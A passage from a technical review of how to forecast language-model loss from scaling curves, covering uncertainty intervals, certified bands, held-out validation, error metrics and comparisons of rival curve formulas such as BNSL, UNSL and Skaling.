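A lowest-loss envelope also makes it hard to estimate uncertainty by resampling. The simulated sweep has four runs at each budget, one per model size. If the forecaster resamples within each budget, the lowest-loss run at a given budget is missing from 32% of the resamples, and a run of another size takes its place. At 10^18 FLOPs this raises the frontier point by at least 0.28 nats, or 14 times the noise. The minimum of a resample can never be lower than the original minimum, so these errors can only raise the frontier. The resulting interval mostly measures the gaps in loss between model sizes.

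If each size has several seeds, the forecaster can keep every size and resample only the seeds within it, though resampling just two or three seeds will understate the noise. Otherwise, the forecaster can repeatedly add simulated noise to every run's loss, take the minima again and refit. Each repeat selects lucky runs again, so the average of the new forecasts minus the original forecast estimates the selection bias. Fitted parabolas and surfaces are less sensitive to a missing run, as long as enough others remain near the minimum.

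### The Chinchilla interval

A bootstrap can fail even when the resampling is sound, as it did in the Chinchilla paper. The paper's surface fit gave an interval about 0.001 wide for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recovered 115 of the runs from the drawing instructions in a published figure, bootstrapped the fit again, and got a width of about 0.045.

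Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the search in each resample from the constants fitted to all the data. This is consistent with the early stopping that the original authors confirmed. A search that starts from those constants and stops too soon barely changes them, so every resample returns nearly the same values.

A simple calculation would have revealed the problem. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so making it 45 times narrower would take about 2,000 times as many runs, or more than 200,000 in total.

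The interval is for model size, not loss, but the same shortcut would also make a loss interval too narrow. Each resample needs its own full search from several starting points. Bootstrap constants that cluster tightly around the original ones are a warning sign that the interval is too narrow.

### Near-optimal fits

A bootstrap resamples the data and keeps one fit per resample. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead keep the data fixed and look at all near-optimal fits, meaning every setting of the constants whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. A local optimiser cannot list these reliably because it may never visit a distant region that fits just as well, so their method works by ruling out regions that contain no near-optimal fits.

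It uses the change of variables and the boxes of constants described earlier. For a saturating power law,

L = E + R·r^s, with r = e^(−α) and s = ln(C/C_min)

where C_min is the smallest budget and R is the reducible loss there. Since s is never negative at or above C_min, the top corner of a box, with the highest E, R and r, gives the highest prediction at every budget.

Suppose a box contains E from 1.70 to 1.75, R from 1.6 to 1.7 and α from 0.20 to 0.22. The highest prediction in the box at 10^22 FLOPs is 2.02, but the measured loss there is 2.165, so every curve in the box misses that point by more than 0.14 nats. The square of this miss is more than 50 times the best fit's sum of squares over all five points, so the algorithm can discard the box without trying any curve inside it.

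### Certified prediction bands

To find the highest loss that any near-optimal fit predicts at a target budget, Mlodozeniec and Frei change the order of the search:

1. Take the remaining box whose top corner has the highest prediction at the target.
2. If every fit in the box is certain to be within the tolerance, plus a small slack, stop. The prediction at the top corner is the upper edge of the band.
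3. Otherwise split the box in two, and discard either half if no fit in it could be within the tolerance.
4. Return to the first step.

A mirrored search finds the lower edge. The band is certified, meaning that no near-optimal fit in the range searched gives a forecast outside it. For a curve with three constants, finding each edge took at most 45 seconds.

The paper's main demonstration uses ten synthetic points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2% noise. Two saturating power laws fit these points with fitting losses within 1% of the minimum, but at 3×10^23 FLOPs they differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. At that scale, the certified band runs from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239.

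Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often real data are this ambiguous. The true curve is a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data. Its loss at 3×10^23 FLOPs is about 0.045, far below the certified band, because the near-optimal fits all level off. A forecaster could have suspected a problem with these fits from the residuals, which average about 6%, nearly four times what 2% noise alone would leave.

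They also examined four real sets of runs: Chinchilla, Llama 3, 149 runs on the DCLM web-text dataset, and 81 runs from an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-constant loss surface to each set with the usual grid of starting points, then looked for other surfaces that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most and least optimistic surfaces by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

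A certified search over five constants at such a tight tolerance exceeded the compute budget, so these ranges come from local searches, which may have missed more extreme fits. But the ranges also partly reflect poor optimisation. The original fits had not reached the minimum fitting loss, and reaching it would have left fewer rival fits. The 14- to 146-fold ranges are good evidence that an ordinary fit should not be trusted alone, but weaker evidence that the data themselves are so ambiguous.

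The same gap also looks larger as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss, because the frontier is so flat. In the five-point example, the range of 1.90 to 2.03 nats corresponds to more than a hundredfold range of compute on the best-fitting curve.

### Why a certified band is not a probability interval

A 1% tolerance on the sum of squares does not correspond to a 99% probability, or to any other. In the five-point example, every least-squares fit whose sum of squares is within 1% of the minimum predicts a loss within about 0.004 nats of 1.97. The 90% range is about 16 times wider and includes fits whose sum of squares is nearly four times the minimum.

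When a curve is fitted by least squares and the noise is normal with known standard deviation σ, an approximate 90% range for the forecast covers the forecasts from every fit whose sum of squares is at most 2.71σ² above the minimum. This holds only if the curve has the right form and the noise is independent. The Huber loss has no equally simple rule.

Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that their analysis takes each set of runs as given and does not account for how the losses would change if someone retrained the models. A certified band is therefore most useful for checking whether an optimiser overlooked a very different fit, and should accompany a bootstrap instead of replacing it.

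### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian forecast starts from a probability distribution over curves, called the prior, which is chosen before seeing the data. Curves that fit the points well gain weight, and the weighted forecasts form a distribution for the loss at the target. An interval taken from this distribution depends on the prior and the assumed noise.

The prior for the floor, E, matters most. With a flat prior, the forecast in the five-point example has roughly the same standard error as before, 0.038 nats at 10^24 FLOPs. With a prior that has a standard error of 0.03, the precision of the Chinchilla refit, the forecast's standard error drops to about 0.015. The prior alone removes more than half of the uncertainty, so it needs good support. A floor taken from models with a different tokenizer or validation text would be a poor choice.

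Ordinary sampling is harder with priors over curves that have breaks. Lee and colleagues use a prior-data fitted network, a neural network that learns to make the Bayesian forecast directly. They generate 1.6 million artificial noisy curves from the prior, hide the later part of each one, and train the network to predict a probability distribution for the hidden values. The trained network takes the points of a real curve and returns a distribution for the values at larger scales in one pass.

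The method's prior includes smooth falling curves, falling curves with up to three breaks, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. It assumes no further break once the last observed stretch is falling. A well-trained frontier is always falling, so when applied to one, the method rules out a break beyond the observed data, which is what worries a forecaster most.

Lee and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. On 192 training curves of language models, their network had a mean squared calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for ordinary Bayesian fits of single formulas. An error of 0.062 still corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between stated and actual frequency, so an 80% interval might contain the truth only 55% of the time. These curves show performance against the amount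 of training data, so calibration on compute frontiers could be better or worse.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the errors of past forecasts. The forecaster collects n forecasts for which someone later trained the larger model, and sorts their absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the error at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. This needs at least nine forecasts, and with exactly nine the half-width is the largest error.

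The method requires no particular curve or noise distribution. It can cover all four sources of error because all four affected past forecasts. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case is the same kind as the old ones, so its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

This condition is hard to satisfy in a scaling study. Within one study, a developer can check only forecasts from small pilot runs to larger ones, usually over a short distance. Even when the curve is right, the standard error in the five-point example is 37% larger for a hundredfold extrapolation than for a tenfold one. Dividing each past error by its standard error before ranking can correct for this increase, but not for a frontier that changes shape beyond the pilot runs.

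Other model families can supply cases at the right extrapolation distance, but these are useful only if the new family resembles them in tuning, data and fitting method. Developers may also be more willing to publish forecasts that succeeded, which would make an interval based on published forecasts too narrow.

### Reporting a forecast as a range

A reader needs the range together with the assumptions behind it. For the five-point example, a short report could run as follows:

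The forecast loss at 10^24 FLOPs, 100 times the compute of the largest pilot run, is 1.97 nats, with a 90% range of 1.90 to 2.03. The range assumes a saturating power law and independent seed noise of 0.02 nats. Refitting the curve with one compute budget left out at a time gives forecasts from 1.92 to 2.00.

This range is for the average loss over many seeds. A single large run adds its own noise, and if that noise is also 0.02 nats, the range widens slightly to about 1.90 to 2.04. The report should say whether it forecasts the average loss or the loss of a single run. If a developer will use the forecast to decide how much compute to buy, the report should give the range in compute for a given loss as well as the range in nats.

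Each of the other plausible curves needs its own forecast and range, because how much the forecasts disagree is also a test of the curves. Averaging the forecasts into one number would hide that disagreement. If there is a certified band, it should be labeled with its tolerance, not a confidence level.

It also helps to list what could move all the runs in the same direction, such as an undertrained group of small models, an error in counting FLOPs or a planned change of training data for the large model. Resampling cannot reveal these problems because every resample contains them. A forecaster who cannot quantify such a risk can at least state whether it would raise or lower the loss.

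## Choosing among rival curves by their error on held-out larger models

Several curves can fit the same frontier points about equally well but give different forecasts. The most direct way to choose among them is to fit each curve to the smaller models only, predict the losses of larger models that already exist, and compare the errors.

Zholus and colleagues used held-out larger models to choose a curve in October 2026 for RoboJEPA, their family of robot world models. The loss is the distance between the features a model predicts for future video frames and the actual features of those frames, so it is not in nats. They fitted four curves to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tested the curves on models with 4 and 8 billion. The test scenes came from DROID, recorded on a real robot arm, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

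| Curve | Mean absolute error, DROID | Mean absolute error, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| BNSL, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| UNSL, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |
| Saturating power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |

They adopted the second-order law, which had the lowest error on both sets. The reliability of that ranking depends on how they split the models, how they scored the errors and how many independent runs they included in the test.

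### The procedure

A full test takes more steps than a single split:

1. Write down the candidate curves, the fitting loss, the search settings and the score before looking at the large models.
2. Set aside the most expensive run, with all its checkpoints and cooldowns, as a final test.
3. Hold out the next largest budget or model size whole, and rebuild the frontier from the runs that remain.
4. Fit every candidate to that frontier, predict the held-out losses and record each error with its sign.
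5. Move the cut-off to a smaller scale and repeat, so that each candidate makes several forecasts.
6. Choose a curve from these results.
7. Refit it to everything except the final run, write down a prediction with a range, and then look at that run's loss.
8. Refit it to all the runs for the real forecast.

The last step matters because the largest budget influences an extrapolation most, so a forecast that leaves it out wastes the most useful data.

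Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, repeated the test at several cut-offs, which can show whether predictions improve as the fit includes more model sizes. Their probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect, for example, harmful requests. In each model family, they fitted their law to the smallest three or more models and predicted the error at the next size before measuring it. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

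Choosing the number of breaks in a BNSL also means choosing between curves. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few of the points available for fitting, choosing the number of breaks by the error on those points, and not using the real test points to make the choice.

The RoboJEPA comparison used only one cut-off and kept no run for a final test. It used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models both to choose the best curve and to calculate that curve's published error. That error, 0.0006, is the lowest of four, so it is probably slightly too low, but this selection effect alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between it and the saturating law's error. With eight model sizes, Zholus and colleagues could have predicted the results for the 1-, 2- and 4-billion-parameter models in turn, each from the sizes below it, and saved the largest model for a final test.

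### Holding out sizes or budgets

Holding out every run above some compute budget tests a loss forecast more directly. The budgets below that cut-off keep all their model sizes, so their frontier points remain as accurate as before.

Holding out the largest sizes also removes those models from the lower budgets. The highest remaining budgets may then have no model that is large enough, which makes their lowest losses too high and the fitted curve too flat. A curve can therefore fail the test because the frontier was incomplete. But holding out sizes does show whether the training recipe still works on a bigger model.

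Testing on held-out larger models can also involve only a short extrapolation in compute. Each training step of RoboJEPA's 8-billion-parameter model takes 3.8 times the compute of a step at 2 billion, and a step at 4 billion takes 1.9 times. If all three models trained for the same number of steps, the held-out runs used at most 3.8 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Checkpoints from the first half of the 4-billion run, or the first quarter of the 8-billion run, would have used less compute than that largest fitted run, so predicting them with a curve in compute alone would be interpolation.

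*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) fitted six formulas to 76 losses from three model sizes and tested them with five kinds of held-out set, including the longest runs of each size and one complete size. Every formula predicted a complete held-out size much less accurately than longer runs of sizes used in fitting, partly because only two sizes were left to fit. An extrapolation error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was held out.

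### Why random splits are too easy

In ordinary machine learning, developers often hold out a random tenth of the data to test a model. With a scaling curve, most of the runs held out this way fall between fitted runs with lower and higher compute, so the test measures interpolation.

Curves that differ greatly beyond the data can perform equally well on a random split of it. For example, the saturating law and the two second-order curves compared with it earlier differ by less than the seed noise within the fitted range, so this test would rarely tell them apart.

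Putting checkpoints from one run on both sides of the split makes the test even easier. Their errors are not independent, so a curve that fits deviations specific to that run scores better. The same is true of cooldowns that branch from one constant-learning-rate run, so the parent run and all its cooldowns have to go on one side.

*Practical Scaling Laws* similarly holds out roughly the top 10% of runs by compute, or by amount of unique data, and never splits runs with the same value between the fit and the test.

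### Measuring the error

For a predicted loss P and a measured loss L, the usual scores are:

- Mean absolute error (MAE): the average of |P − L|, in the units of the loss.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE): the average of |P − L|/L, as a percentage.
- Root mean squared log error (RMSLE): the square root of the average of (ln P − ln L)².
- Error as equivalent compute: the ratio between the run's actual budget and the budget at which a reference frontier has the loss P.

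The first two count an error in proportion to its size. RMSLE squares the errors, so one large miss can dominate it. Equivalent compute gives more weight to errors at large budgets, where the frontier is flatter.

These differences can change the ranking. Suppose two curves predict the loss on the true frontier behind the simulated runs at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOPs. Curve P is too high by 0.012 nats at all three budgets. Curve Q is too high by 0.002, 0.002 and 0.030 nats.

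| Score | Curve P | Curve Q | Better curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.0120 | 0.0113 | Q |
| MAPE | 0.59% | 0.57% | Q |
| RMSLE | 0.0059 | 0.0088 | P |
| Equivalent compute, average factor | 1.38 | 1.47 | P |

P is the better choice here for extrapolating further, because Q's error jumps at the largest budget. The jump is easier to see in the individual errors than in any of the four averages.

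Percentage errors also look small when most of the loss is irreducible. At 10^24 FLOPs, an error of 1% is 0.02 nats, or 14% of the reducible loss. Expressing the error as equivalent compute avoids this problem, but this requires a reference curve and gives no finite value if the prediction is below that curve's floor. On RoboJEPA's fitted saturating curve at 3×10^22 FLOPs, an error of 0.0006 is equivalent to about 9% of the compute, and an error of 0.0020 to about 34%.

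The sign of the error is worth keeping because if a curve's forecasts are too low at every cut-off, its next forecast will probably be too low as well. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) reports the mean absolute relative error, but keeps the sign when there is only one larger model so that readers can see whether the prediction was too high or too low.

Because a single final checkpoint can be unusually good or bad, Choshen and colleagues average the relative error over several checkpoints near the end of the largest model's training. This smooths out short-term fluctuations but doesn't add independent runs.

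For a compute-optimal forecast, the relevant error is the one on held-out runs near the best ratio of data to parameters, and averaging over all runs can hide it. Videau and colleagues held out 112 high-compute runs, and their Skaling formula had the lowest error overall. Near the best ratio, however, fitting a separate power law for each ratio gave a slightly lower error, 0.77% against 0.88% for Skaling.

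### Simple baselines

A small error is easy to achieve if the loss barely changes between the fitted and held-out models. Comparing a curve's error with the errors of two simple baselines can show whether this is the case. One baseline predicts the same loss as the largest model in the fit, and the other extends a straight line through the last two fitted points on logarithmic axes.

The next table shows the errors of both baselines and three curves on the simulated frontier points. Each entry is the predicted loss minus the measured loss, in nats.

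| Method | Fit to 10^20, predict 10^21 | Fit to 10^20, predict 10^22 | Fit to 10^21, predict 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.242 | +0.399 | +0.157 |
| Line through the last two points | −0.095 | −0.231 | −0.062 |
| Pure power law, all points | −0.125 | −0.276 | −0.168 |
| Saturating power law | −0.050 | −0.112 | −0.028 |
| Second-order power law | too few points | too few points | +0.030 |

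The saturating law beats both baselines every time. The pure power law never beats the line through the last two points, and in the last column it does worse than predicting no change. The high-loss points at small budgets make its curve too steep at large budgets. From the same starting data, the saturating law's error more than doubles when the extrapolation distance grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, so a low error over a short distance is weak evidence of accuracy over a long one.

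Wu and Wei compared their law with a simple baseline, a line through the two largest models. The law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, and the line did so in 54%. Without the baseline, a reader might have credited the law with all of the 72%.

A baseline should also match the claim being tested. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts the benchmark accuracy of large models from the results of smaller models given varying amounts of help with the questions. Its baseline is an S-shaped curve fitted to the accuracies without help, so comparing the two forecasts shows whether the measurements with help improved the prediction.

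The RoboJEPA comparison covers only the four curves, with no baseline that predicts constant loss. On the rounded second-order curve, the loss falls by about 0.005 over the last factor of 3.8 in compute, so such a baseline would miss the highest-compute checkpoint by about that much and the others by less. The best curve's error of 0.0006 is smaller than this, but an error of 0.0020 is less impressive by comparison.

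### R², AIC, BIC and cross-validation

When there are too few large models to hold out, researchers often compare curves by how well they fit. R² measures the share of the variation in the losses that a curve accounts for. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the losses from their mean. On a frontier, R² is almost always high because any smoothly falling curve follows most of the drop. The pure power law in the last column of the table has an R² of 0.990 on the four points it was fitted to, but it predicts the fifth less accurately than assuming no change would.

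R² also never falls when a forecaster adds a constant to a least-squares fit. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) correct for this with a penalty. For n independent, normally distributed errors, k fitted constants and a sum of squared residuals S, they are

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n

and lower is better. AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new measurements at the same budgets. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each curve when its constants are uncertain, and with enough data it tends to select the true curve if that curve is among the candidates. For small samples, AICc adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC.

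The formula chosen in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* has 18 constants and fits 76 losses with a root mean squared error of 0.00325, so n·ln(S/n) is about −871. Adding the AICc penalty of 48 gives the published AICc of −823, and adding the BIC penalty of 78 gives the published BIC of −793.

These criteria work poorly on frontier data. With five points, the AICc correction adds 24 to the score of a saturating power law and is undefined for a second-order law because its denominator is zero. With many correlated points, the penalty for extra constants is too small. The table shows how much an extra constant has to reduce the sum of squares to improve each score.

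| Number of points | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 47 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.13% | 0.49% |

If the 1,500 points are readings from a few training curves, a 0.5% reduction is meaningless, but both criteria would still accept the extra constant.

Cross-validation needs no formula for the penalty. The forecaster leaves out part of the data, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the part left out, and repeats this for each part. This estimates the curve's error on runs like those left out. If the parts are chosen at random, it tests interpolation, as above. Leaving out one whole compute budget at a time is better, but only the round that leaves out the largest budget tests extrapolation to larger budgets.

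Within the range of the data, these measures can show that a curve misses a real bend or that a second break adds nothing, but they don't measure the curve's error at larger budgets. The second-order law in the last column passes exactly through all four of its points, so R² is 1 and AIC falls without limit. It forecasts a loss of 2.12 at 10^24 FLOPs, while the true loss is 1.96. The saturating law fits slightly less well, but its forecast of 1.92 is closer.

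*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found a similar mismatch in toy systems that discover equations. A stretched exponential had the best AIC in 49% of 213 short runs, and a power law in 16%. In runs of at least 200 epochs, a saturating power law ranked first in all five comparisons. On the toy data, though, a pure power law gave the best forecasts of later values, because the short runs ended before growth levelled off and did not determine the saturating law's extra constant.

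Researchers still choose curves by these criteria alone. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) fitted four formulas to loss against dataset size and preferred a broken power law because it had the lowest AICc. That result is reasonable evidence of a bend in the measured range, but it doesn't test the curve's forecast beyond that range.

### The argument for judging by extrapolation

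In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should validate a scaling law by how well it extrapolates, instead of only reporting the best-fitting constants. Their example is an image model trained on subsets of a large photo collection and tested on ImageNet classification with ten examples per class.

Researchers fitted saturating power laws to results from up to 500 million training images, fixing the exponent at several values between 0.24 and 0.40 and estimating the other constants each time. The curves overlapped almost completely on the fitted data. An exponent of 0.24 fitted that data best, but 0.40 gave the most accurate predictions for 1 to 2 billion images. A difference between two architectures' best-fitting exponents could therefore be little more than noise.

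The example concerns constants within one formula, but the argument also applies to a choice between formulas, because in both cases the data determine the curve well only where there are data. As Mlodozeniec and Frei's near-optimal fits illustrate, a formula can have many good fits, and its held-out error depends on which one the optimiser happens to return. Two formulas can therefore swap ranks when someone improves the search. If a formula's near-optimal fits give held-out errors from 0.001 to 0.004, a rival with an error of 0.002 does not beat it.

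Using the results from 1 to 2 billion images to select the exponent 0.40 in effect makes them fitting data, so only a still larger run can test the choice. In their main experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also extrapolated by no more than a factor of two, because they fitted each curve to the lower half of the range and tested it on the upper half.

Testing on held-out models can't detect a change in the trend that occurs beyond the largest of them. Caballero and colleagues show this with a small model that learns to add four-digit numbers. Its error starts to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, and their curve predicted the later results only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed data up to 415. A curve fitted and tested only below that point could have had a very low held-out error and still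 failed to predict the faster fall.

### What a few held-out runs can show

The fairest way to compare two curves is with paired errors, subtracting one curve's absolute error from the other's on each held-out run and checking whether the differences mostly have the same sign. An unlucky run that raises both errors then has less effect on the comparison.

If two curves are equally likely to be closer on each of m independent held-out runs, the two-sided probability that one curve is closer on all of them is 2^(1−m). This is 50% for two runs and doesn't fall below 5% until there are six. Few scaling studies can hold out six independent runs among their largest models.

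More checkpoints from the same run barely help because their errors are correlated. If the errors of m checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.9, 21 checkpoints count as about 1.1 independent runs.

RoboJEPA's appendix lists 33 held-out checkpoints, 21 from the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 from the 8-billion one. Zholus and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate and branched short cooldowns from it, so the checkpoints of each size probably share most of their training. If so, the test is closer to having two independent runs than 33. The 4-billion model also makes up 64% of the average error, although errors on the 8-billion model better indicate how well a curve will predict a bigger model. Averaging within each size first would give the two sizes equal weight.

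The second-order law also had the lowest held-out error on RoboCasa, so its advantage is less likely to be an accident of one set of test scenes. But both results come from the same trained models, so an unusually good or bad 8-billion-parameter run would affect both.

*Practical Scaling Laws* compares formulas by their paired win rates. It resamples the small training runs 200 times, refits two formulas to each resample, and counts how often each has the lower RMSLE on the held-out runs. The win rates show whether the ranking depends on which small runs are in the fit. The held-out runs stay the same, so the win rates do not show whether the ranking would hold for a new set of large models.

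The paper then applies a sign test to the 200 results, treating them as independent. In one comparison, its own formula won 62% of the resamples, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009. With 50 resamples, the same win rate would have given about 0.12. Drawing more resamples can therefore shrink the p-value without training another model. The win rate is the informative number, and 62% is a modest lead.

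### What the RoboJEPA test settles

Zholus and colleagues describe the fit in two ways. According to the main text, they fitted each curve to the frontier points of the smaller models. According to the appendix, they fitted "both laws" (BNSL and UNSL) to 47 checkpoints of those models, which seems to include checkpoints above the frontier. If they fitted the second-order and saturating laws only to frontier points, the comparison was uneven. Checkpoints above the frontier would pull BNSL, as a function of compute, upwards. UNSL would be less affected because it was fitted as a surface in model size and data, but fitting it was then a different task from fitting the other three. The ranking of the second-order law against the saturating law is therefore more reliable than the ranking of either against BNSL or UNSL.

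The constants for DROID, as printed, are E = 0.182, A = 108.8 and an exponent of 0.151 for the saturating law, and E = 0.218, A = 7.96×10^(−19), α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308 for the second-order law. They give these losses:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Saturating | Second-order | Difference | Second-order local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.000 | 0.43 |
| 9.5×10^22 (largest run) | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.004 | 0.53 |
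| 3×10^23 | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.008 | 0.59 |
| 10^24 | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.64 |

The agreement at 10^22 is only approximate, because rounding α to 1.91 can alone change the second-order loss by nearly 0.005. At 10^24 that curve has so little reducible loss left that the same rounding changes the loss by less than 0.001, which is too little to explain the gap of 0.011. The gap at 10^24 is larger on RoboCasa, where the forecasts are 0.153 and 0.175.

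The two curves therefore begin to separate at the held-out models. The losses of these models are evidence that the saturating law, as fitted to the small models, falls too far. They are weaker evidence that the local exponent will keep rising, from 0.53 at the largest run to 0.64 at 10^24 and higher after that, because a saturating law with a higher floor might also have passed close to the large models. BNSL's constants are another reason not to read much into the exact shape. On RoboCasa, its one break is at 2.6×10^36 FLOPs, about 13 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so the fit approximates a steadily steepening curve with the early part of a very gradual break.

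The second-order law is the sensible choice for forecasting a model with a few times more compute than the largest run. Both forecasts belong in the report for a model at 10^24, which is ten times the compute of the largest run.

### A decision rule

A forecaster can first drop any curve that fails to beat the simple baselines at most cut-offs. Zhao and Ren also recommend checking the residuals for a trend, which would suggest that the slope or floor is changing. A curve whose held-out errors all have the same sign and grow with distance has such a trend, even if its average error is low.

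Among the rest, one curve is a clear winner if it has the lowest error for most cut-offs, including the one with the longest extrapolation, and if its lead is larger than the noise in the held-out losses. It should also still lead when error is measured by RMSLE instead of MAE, and after a more thorough search for each curve's constants. A curve that wins at a distance of 4 can be trusted at about that distance. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully across one order of magnitude, but warn that comparing curves over longer extrapolations eventually means comparing little more than their estimated floors.

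Often there is no clear winner. In the simulated example, the saturating and second-order laws miss the 10^22 point by 0.028 and 0.030 nats, and the difference is a tenth of the seed noise. The next thing to compare is then their forecasts for the target:

- If the forecasts differ by less than their own uncertainty, the choice hardly matters, and the curve with fewer constants is easier to fit and check.
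- If they differ by more, the report should give both, with a range that covers both. In the example they are 1.92 and 2.12, and choosing one because its error was 0.002 lower would hide nearly all the uncertainty.
- If the decision depends on which is right, the best use of more compute is a run at a budget where the curves disagree by several times the noise. For RoboJEPA, a run at 3×10^23 FLOPs would do, provided that the noise is well below the predicted gap of 0.008.

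The forecaster then tests the chosen curve once, on a final run that was not used to fit or choose it. If that run's loss falls outside the predicted range, the forecaster can add the run to the data and choose again, but testing the new curve requires another run, because its error on the old one now measures only fit.

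## How the rival curves have performed on larger models

Researchers have tested scaling curves on larger models in two ways. Retrospective comparisons test several curves on held-out runs from an existing collection, but usually extrapolate only over short distances. In a true forecast, a developer commits to a prediction before the large run has finished. These forecasts can extrapolate much further, but most test a single curve on very few runs.

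### Comparisons on existing runs

The table lists the main retrospective comparisons. The additive surface is Chinchilla's, and the bounded form is the surface from *Practical Scaling Laws* that levels off at L0. A dash marks a held-out set with no single extrapolation distance.

| Curve on trial | Data | Held out | Distance | Score | Winner, with rivals in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSL (2022) | 72 curves of image-classification error against training images | Larger training sets | Mostly up to 2 | RMSLE | BNSL on 69% of curves (M4 on 14%) |
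| BNSL (2022) | 20 curves of language loss or error against training data | Larger training sets | Mostly up to 2 | RMSLE | BNSL on 75% (M1 and M3 on 10% each) |
| UNSL (2026) | 23 image tasks | Larger runs | – | RMSLE | UNSL on 61% (a cut-down UNSL on 22%) |
| UNSL (2026) | 9 language tasks | Larger runs | – | RMSLE | UNSL on 89% (a cut-down UNSL on 11%) |
| Skaling (2026) | Farseer grid | 112 runs, the 8 costliest at each of 14 data-to-parameter ratios | – | MAPE | Skaling, 0.60% (Farseer's law 0.80%, additive 2.34%) |
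| Skaling (2026) | Skaling's own grid | 3 runs at about 10^22 FLOPs | About 10 | MAPE | Skaling, 0.70% (Farseer's law 3.98%, additive 5.17%) |
| Bounded form (2026) | 9 collections of runs | Top tenth by compute, or by unique data | – | RMSLE | Bounded form in 16 of 18 tests |
| Saturating power law (2026) | Frontier of tabular models | 4 larger budgets | 1.8 to 10 | MAE | No rival; error of 0.001 to 0.011, depending on the metric |

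Whenever researchers compared rival curves, the one they had proposed themselves performed best. This is a reason to examine how large the margins are and what kind of data they come from.

### Large gains on task scores, small ones on loss

Caballero and colleagues' BNSL tests include five curves of a language model's loss against the amount of training data. These are the closest thing in the tests to a compute frontier. The next table gives the RMSLE on the held-out points as a percentage.

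| Model size | Pure power law (M1) | Saturating power law (M2) | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Adding a floor to the pure power law cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22. Replacing the saturating law with BNSL changed the error by at most 0.07 percentage points, which is less than 0.002 nats for a loss of 2.5. BNSL was better on four of these curves, but the difference is too small to matter much to a forecaster. M4's errors equal M2's for four of the five models, so the ceiling made no difference there. These results hold only for short extrapolations.

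BNSL's biggest wins came from image classification. For one large network classifying ImageNet photos after ten examples per class, the RMSLE was 0.127 for the saturating law and 0.007 for BNSL. On most of the 72 image curves, M1 and M2 have exactly the same error, which implies that M2's fitted floor was zero. These error rates probably fall slowly near chance level and faster later, and adding a floor does not help fit a curve that steepens. BNSL sometimes lost by a lot, as on a different photo collection and network, where its RMSLE was 0.213 and the saturating law's was 0.125.

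Differences in fitting procedure may also account for some of the gap, because Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL themselves but took the errors for M1 to M4 from Alabdulmohsin's group.

Caballero and colleagues compared surfaces rather than curves, testing UNSL against the additive surface, a version of the additive surface for repeated data, and three simplified versions of UNSL. Neither the additive surface nor its repeated-data version was the most accurate on any task. On the original Chinchilla runs, UNSL's error was 0.38%, against 1.72% for the additive surface. But one simplified version reached 0.44%, and the difference between it and full UNSL is about the size of the standard error. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore comes from features that the simplified version also has, including a term in which model size and training length can combine.

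In the UNSL results, two different networks have identical errors for two of the rival laws, down to the last digit, which suggests a copying mistake. UNSL counts as the winner for both networks, so correcting any mistake could lower its score by at most two tasks out of 23.

### Why the same law wins one test and loses another

Farseer's law, which has nine constants, gives strangely varied results on the Farseer grid:

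| Held-out runs | Source | Additive surface | Farseer's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Videau and colleagues | 1.48% | 2.37% |
| More data | Videau and colleagues | 1.98% | 4.13% |
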